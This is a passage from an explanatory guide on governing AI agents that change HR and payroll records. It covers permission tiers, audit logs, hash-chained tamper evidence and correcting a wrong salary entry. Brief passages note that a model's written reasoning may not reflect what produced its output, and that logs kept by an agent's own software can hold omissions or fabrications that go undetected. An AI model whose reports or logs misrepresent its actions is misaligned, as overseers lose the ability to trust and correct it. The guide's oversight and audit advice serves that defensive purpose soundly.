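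Loosening the rules should be harder than tightening them. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, which covers AI agents on a platform for software developers, offers a useful model. Administrators set each tool to "Always Allow", "Always Ask" or "Always Deny" for a whole group, and a project within the group can only keep that setting or choose a stricter one. Under the same rule in HR, a local office could restore approval by itself but would need head office to remove it. If a persistent error prevents GitLab's system from determining which rules apply, the agent gets no tools.

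The feature is still in beta, and its documentation gives conflicting defaults for when no rule has been set. One passage gives "Always Ask" for writes, and another gives "Always Allow" for any tool. An employer using a product like this should set and test every rule itself.

### Is a month long enough for pay?

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent looks after cloud systems and can, for example, restart a slow application. Microsoft advises customers to start in review mode, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then allow autonomy for the patterns they consistently approve. Customers set the level of autonomy separately for each trigger, up to a global cap.

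This advice is reasonable for restarting an application, because the same restart may come up many times in a month and people can tell within minutes whether it worked. Microsoft recommends autonomy for incidents on test systems but review for incidents on live ones, and payroll is a live system.

Pay errors take longer to show. If the agent enters a wrong salary on the first day of a four-week trial, the worker may see it on a payslip at the end of the month and ask about it a week later, after the trial has ended. Four weeks will usually include one monthly payroll run but may well miss the annual pay round, bonuses and the change of tax year, when the agent will get requests it hasn't handled before.

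"Consistently approve" is also a weak test because approvers who read nothing approve consistently too. Two weeks also produces too few changes to judge the error rate. An employer with 500 changes to pay and hours a month would see about 250 in that time. Even if all 250 were correct, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, seven times the break-even rate for a $2,000 loss. Lowering that upper bound to the break-even rate of 0.17% would take 1,800 changes, all correct, or nearly four months' worth.

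Even then, testing whether an employer can do without approvals may cost more than dropping them would save. If a specialist needs ten minutes to check a pay change properly, 1,800 checks take 300 hours and cost $13,500 at $45 an hour. Approving 500 changes a month costs about $1,000, so the checks would cost more than a year of approvals. A company with ten pay changes a month would need 15 years to reach 1,800, and approving its changes takes 20 minutes a month.

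## Audit trails and the correction of wrong entries

Neither an approval step nor its alternatives will stop every wrong entry. To find out how an entry was made, the employer needs an audit trail, which is a lasting log of who or what read or changed a record, when, on what basis and with whose approval.

Suppose Dana's employer had an approval gate, but the screen showed only the new hours and an HR specialist accepted them. Dana complains on 30 April, after her second short payslip. The specialist has handled hundreds of changes since approving this one and doesn't remember it.

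### What the log must hold

| What to record | Entry for Dana's hours |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Change 4817 and Dana's employee number |
| Agent | Its name and version, and the versions of its language model, instructions and tools |
| Acting for | Dana's manager, who sent the email |
| Source | The email's reference number and the words "moves to a four-day week from March" |
| Values | Weekly hours from 40 to 32, with 32 marked as inferred |
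| Approver | The HR specialist, who accepted without editing |
| What the approver saw | A copy of the screen: "Weekly hours: 40 to 32, from 1 March" |
| Times | Email, proposal, approval and write, all on 20 February, and the effective date, 1 March |

With this entry, an investigator can quickly see that the quoted passage doesn't mention 32 and that the specialist never saw the email. Without the copy of the screen, the specialist would look careless, and the employer might order more training when it should have changed the screen.

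The recorded versions help the employer look for similar errors. If the vendor replaced the language model on 10 February, entries from before and after that date need separate checks. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, would also record the version of the approval gate. The gate's current settings don't show which writes needed approval in February.

The sample audit record in Vale's post includes the time, the person or program that started the query, the workers and field names involved, and the approver of a write, but no values. Someone reading it in May would learn that the agent had changed Dana's hours, but not that it had changed them from 40 to 32.

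If an approver edits a proposal, the log needs both versions. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a draft standard that stores each human edit as the difference between the two versions, with a reason and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. They also warn that a log may not distinguish a deliberate refusal to decide from a request that timed out. If Dana's promised raise never arrived, the employer would want to know which had happened.

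*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers also log the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. In Dana's case, that log might show the agent multiplying four days by eight hours. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its answer, so an investigator should treat it only as a clue.

### Telling an agent from a worker

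An agent that signs in with a worker's password or access token can leave the same traces as that worker. If Dana's manager gives an AI assistant his login and it changes her hours, the log shows that he changed them. He may truthfully deny it, but nobody can tell from the log whether he or the assistant made the change.

The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency from a digital identity group, describes the use of people's logins by AI agents as widespread. The group reports, for example, that insurers have agents deciding claims while signed in as human adjusters, but it gives no figures for how common the practice is. It recommends giving each agent its own credentials, linked to both the software and the person it acts for, and recording that link in every log entry.

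According to Workday's *Agent Security*, when an agent acts for a person, the audit log lists the agent under "By User" and the person under "On Behalf Of User". When the agent acts as itself, the log lists only the agent. Workday recommends separate accounts for the two modes so that nobody confuses them in an audit.

"On Behalf Of" identifies the person whose permissions the agent used, but it doesn't prove that they asked for the change. The entry would be the same if the agent had misinterpreted the request. If an email triggers an agent that acts under its own identity, Dana's manager doesn't appear in either field, so the employer has to find him through the source. An agent that an employee built at home and gave a login would probably appear as the employee.

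### What Workday's reports keep

| Workday report or data source | What it covers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent user audit trail | Activity by agents and the people they acted for | Requires a specific permission |
| Input and output reports | What went into an agent and what came out | Only agents built by Workday |
| Input and output data for custom reports | The same kind of data | The past 30 days, with a delay of up to 20 minutes |
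| Usage data for custom reports | Sessions, skills and numbers of users | The past 30 days |

Dana complained on 30 April, 69 days after the agent read the manager's email on 20 February. The input and output data covers only 30 days, so it would no longer show what the agent had received or produced, though the audit trail could still show who changed her hours. An employer that wants to know why an entry was made, as well as who made it, should therefore export the input and output data at least monthly. It may also have to keep that data for longer by law, since the EU AI Act will require at least six months of logs for high-risk systems.

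Workday tells customers that every action an agent performs is "fully auditable". This is a fair description of the record of who did what, but whether an employer can also see why depends on who built the agent, because Workday limits the input and output reports to its own agents. If a partner's agent changed Dana's hours, her employer would have to get the email and the agent's response from the partner, so it should check before buying that the partner keeps them.

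### Making tampering visible

Vale stores his audit records in a write-once log, which software can add to but not overwrite, and calls it tamper-evident. ANP2 Network, the commenter on Vale's post who suggested tying approvals to content, points out that write-once and tamper-evident are different properties. A tamper-evident log reveals deletions, though it may not prevent them. If a log is only write-once, someone with direct access to the storage could still delete a record, and a later reader couldn't tell that anything was missing.

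The commenter proposes chaining the entries, so that each includes the hash of the one before. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which turns a whole entry into a code of 64 characters. A toy version that works on a pocket calculator adds the new hours to the previous hash, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as its previous hash.

| Entry | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
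|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dana's hours set to 40 | 0 | (0 + 40) × 37 = 1,480 | 480 |
| 2. Dana's hours set to 32 | 480 | (480 + 32) × 37 = 18,944 | 944 |
| 3. Tom's hours set to 36 | 944 | (944 + 36) × 37 = 36,260 | 260 |

Now suppose an administrator wants to hide the mistake and changes the 32 in entry 2 to 40.

| What the administrator alters | What a check of the log finds |
|---|---|
| Only the hours in entry 2 | (480 + 40) × 37 = 19,240, so the hash should be 240, but entry 2 has 944 |
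| Also the hash of entry 2, to 240 | Entry 3 still gives 944 as the previous hash |
| Also both hashes in entry 3 | (240 + 36) × 37 = 10,212, so entry 3 now has 212. Everything matches |

The administrator also had to alter Tom's entry to hide the change to Dana's. In a real log, the administrator would have to alter every entry after Dana's, which a program could do in seconds. The forged log passes every internal check, but it ends in 212 instead of 260, so only someone who has kept the original 260 can detect the change.

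The latest hash therefore has to be stored somewhere the log's administrators can't change it. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, acknowledges this limit in a system that chains its own log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that people still have to trust a log's operator if that operator controls everything around the log. Some researchers regularly publish a hash on a blockchain, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes, though the paper notes that the EU AI Act's logging rule requires neither a blockchain nor cryptographic protection. An HR department could email the latest hash to its outside auditor every evening. Someone could still rewrite the day's entries before the email is sent, so the interval should be short.

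The outside copy also reveals a missing final entry. If someone deletes Tom's entry, the first two entries still form a valid chain, but that chain no longer contains the 260.

### Entries that were false or missing from the start

A hash chain can reveal later changes to a log, but not whether the log was accurate to begin with. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

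An employer can check the agent's log against an outside record, the HR system's own history of changes. If the agent's log lists 640 changes for March and the HR system has 641 from the agent's account, the extra one could be a change the agent made but didn't log, or one made by a person using its account. The check should run in both directions, because the agent may also have logged a change that never reached the personnel record.

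The log entry for an approval should come from the approval service rather than the agent's chat window. If the chat window writes "manager confirmed", that is evidence only that the chat window recorded a confirmation.

Zhao's framework is also useful when an employer claims that a person approved every pay change in March. If the approval log is complete, a single pay change with no matching approval disproves the claim. To prove it, the employer needs a record that would have captured every pay change, including any the agent failed to log, and an approval for each one. If the company lost part of the approval log while moving to new storage, the question stays open, because the missing approvals may have been given.

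### What the log costs in privacy

A log that stores old and new values is in effect a second personnel file. It may still contain a pay figure, or a false remark about somebody's health, long after someone has deleted it from the main record. IT staff and outside vendors may be able to read the log even though they can't access the record.

Replacing values with hashes gives little protection when few values are possible. Weekly hours can only be a number up to 168, so anyone who knows the method can hash each possible number and see which result matches the stored hash. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

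It helps to copy less. Dana's log entry can hold the seven or eight words about her working pattern and a link to the email instead of a full copy. The email then has to remain available for as long as anyone might need the explanation. Zhao recommends that the independent second record contain only the fields needed to check the claim, with limits on who can read it and for how long.

Personal data is hard to delete from a chained log because removing an entry breaks the chain. Kodathala's system encrypts the content of each entry. When someone's data must be deleted, it clears the content but keeps the row, so the chain can still be verified. This works only if the chain depends on something that isn't cleared, such as a separate hash of the encrypted content. The employer can then use the log to prove that a change took place, but not what it was, so it shouldn't clear anything it still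 has a legal duty to keep.

### Correcting Dana's hours

On 4 May, HR starts to put the error right.

| Step | What software can do | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop further use of the 32 | Mark the field as disputed and hold it back from the May payroll | Take the complaint seriously enough to start |
| Find the entry | Search Dana's history for changes to her hours | Confirm that change 4817 caused the short pay |
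| Establish the right value | Gather the email, contract and rota | Ask Dana and her manager what they agreed |
| Add a dated reversal | Prepare an entry that restores 40 hours from 1 March and refers to change 4817 | Approve it |
| Repay Dana | Calculate and pay the difference of $2,000 | Decide whether to cover her late fee |
| Trace every copy | List the programs and accounts that read the 32, and update connected systems | Find downloads, forwarded emails and printouts |
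| Tell those who relied on it | Send notices and record replies | Reconsider decisions based on the 32 |
| Look for the same cause elsewhere | List similar entries | Work out the cause and ask the workers affected |

The reversal needs two dates, an entry date of 4 May and an effective date of 1 March. If HR only entered 40 hours from 4 May, the system would still show Dana at 32 hours for March and April, and Dana would get no back pay. With both dates, the history shows that Dana worked 40 hours in March and that payroll used 32 at the time, which explains the $4,000 payslip. HR should keep the original entry and mark it as replaced.

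Restoring a saved copy of the record from 19 February would bring back the 40, but it would also erase every correct change made since, such as a new phone number. Restoring old data is even more dangerous with payments. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that restoring an earlier state can repeat actions in the outside world unless the system has recorded which ones already took effect. A payroll system restored to its February state and run again might pay Dana her full $5,000 for March on top of the $4,000 she has already received.

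So payroll has to make a new payment for the difference, $1,000 for each of the two months. The same paper describes a research system, Planarian, that stores a compensating action for every change it makes elsewhere and carries out these actions when someone undoes the work. This method works only if such actions exist and succeed. Back pay is a good compensating action for a short salary. But if the 32 hours ended Dana's health cover, the insurer may refuse to restore it from 1 March, and her employer's software cannot reverse that decision.

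Agents generally lack ways to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory over time, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could undo an effect such as a payment. Payroll departments are better placed to correct mistakes because they were correcting past pay long before agents arrived.

Tracing copies is probably the step most likely to be left unfinished. *HR AI Needs a Correction Propagation SLA* recommends mapping where the wrong output went, then collecting a receipt from each system that has accepted the correction. According to the post, the hardest copies to find are those that no longer look like AI output. In Dana's case, such a copy might be a cell in her manager's budget spreadsheet. The log can show that the manager opened a staffing report on 12 March, but not that he copied a figure from it.

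The post also suggests that, for a pay change, everyone should stop relying on the old value within an hour and the map should be ready within four. For work in progress, such as a payroll preview, the people involved should hear within 48 hours. These are one blogger's targets, and there is no evidence that any employer has met them. Still, a deadline is useful because without one each department may assume another has done the work. Some copies, such as archived reports, can keep the 32 if a note points to the correction, and may have to if they are evidence of what the employer knew.

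To look for the same cause elsewhere, HR has to describe it precisely. A program can test whether the agent wrote a number of hours that its source doesn't contain, but "wrong hours" is too vague to search for. Searching for the phrase "four-day week" could miss cases, since another manager may have written that somebody "won't be in on Fridays". Suppose the agent has changed the hours of 60 workers since January, and for 12 of them the number isn't in the source. Some of those 12 numbers will be right, so HR has to ask each worker. Unless the employer changes the agent's instructions or adds a check, the agent may write another such number while HR is asking about the first 12.

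### Logs and reversal in place of approval

Some designers would rather repair errors afterwards than approve changes beforehand. *GoEX* (2024) argued for this early in the development of agents. In its design, a person judges the result of an action after it has happened, and the system makes actions reversible where possible and limits the potential damage where not. For example, the software keeps a copy of an email before deleting it.

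With this approach, no change waits for an approver, and results can be much easier to judge than proposals. An HR specialist may see nothing wrong with a proposed "32 hours", but Dana knows at once that the resulting $4,000 is wrong.

It works only if somebody notices the error and the harm can still be undone. A rough formula combines the two:

```
share of harm removed = share of errors noticed × share of harm undone

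Underpaid workers:      0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60
False review text:      0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10
```

If these assumed inputs are right, correcting underpayments afterwards removes as much harm as having approvers who catch 60% of errors. Later correction does very little about false statements in reviews, and it is poorly suited to overpayments and changes to bank details.

Correcting an error also costs more than approving a change. The staff time spent on Dana's case cost $180, which would pay for 90 approvals at $2 each, so correcting errors afterwards suits writes that are rarely wrong.

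An employer can use both approval and later correction. If approvers prevent 60% of the harm from wrong pay changes, and later correction removes 60% of what remains, together they remove 84%. The combined figure is probably lower in practice, because the errors that approvers miss may also be harder for workers to spot.

Somebody also has to read the log. Workday advises customers to examine the audit log regularly, but at 10,000 writes a month, reading each entry for ten seconds would take about 28 hours a month. A ten-second check wouldn't reveal that Dana's entry is wrong either, because it lists a permitted agent, a plausible number and a named approver. Log readers are more likely to find odd patterns, such as 300 changes at three in the morning, but an automatic alert can find those faster.

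When a wrong value is plausible, it is usually up to the worker to notice it. An employer that stops approving a type of write should therefore notify the worker as soon as the agent makes the change, with a notice as specific as the one for a delayed write. If Dana had received such a notice on 20 February, HR could have restored her hours before the March payroll and avoided having to calculate back pay.
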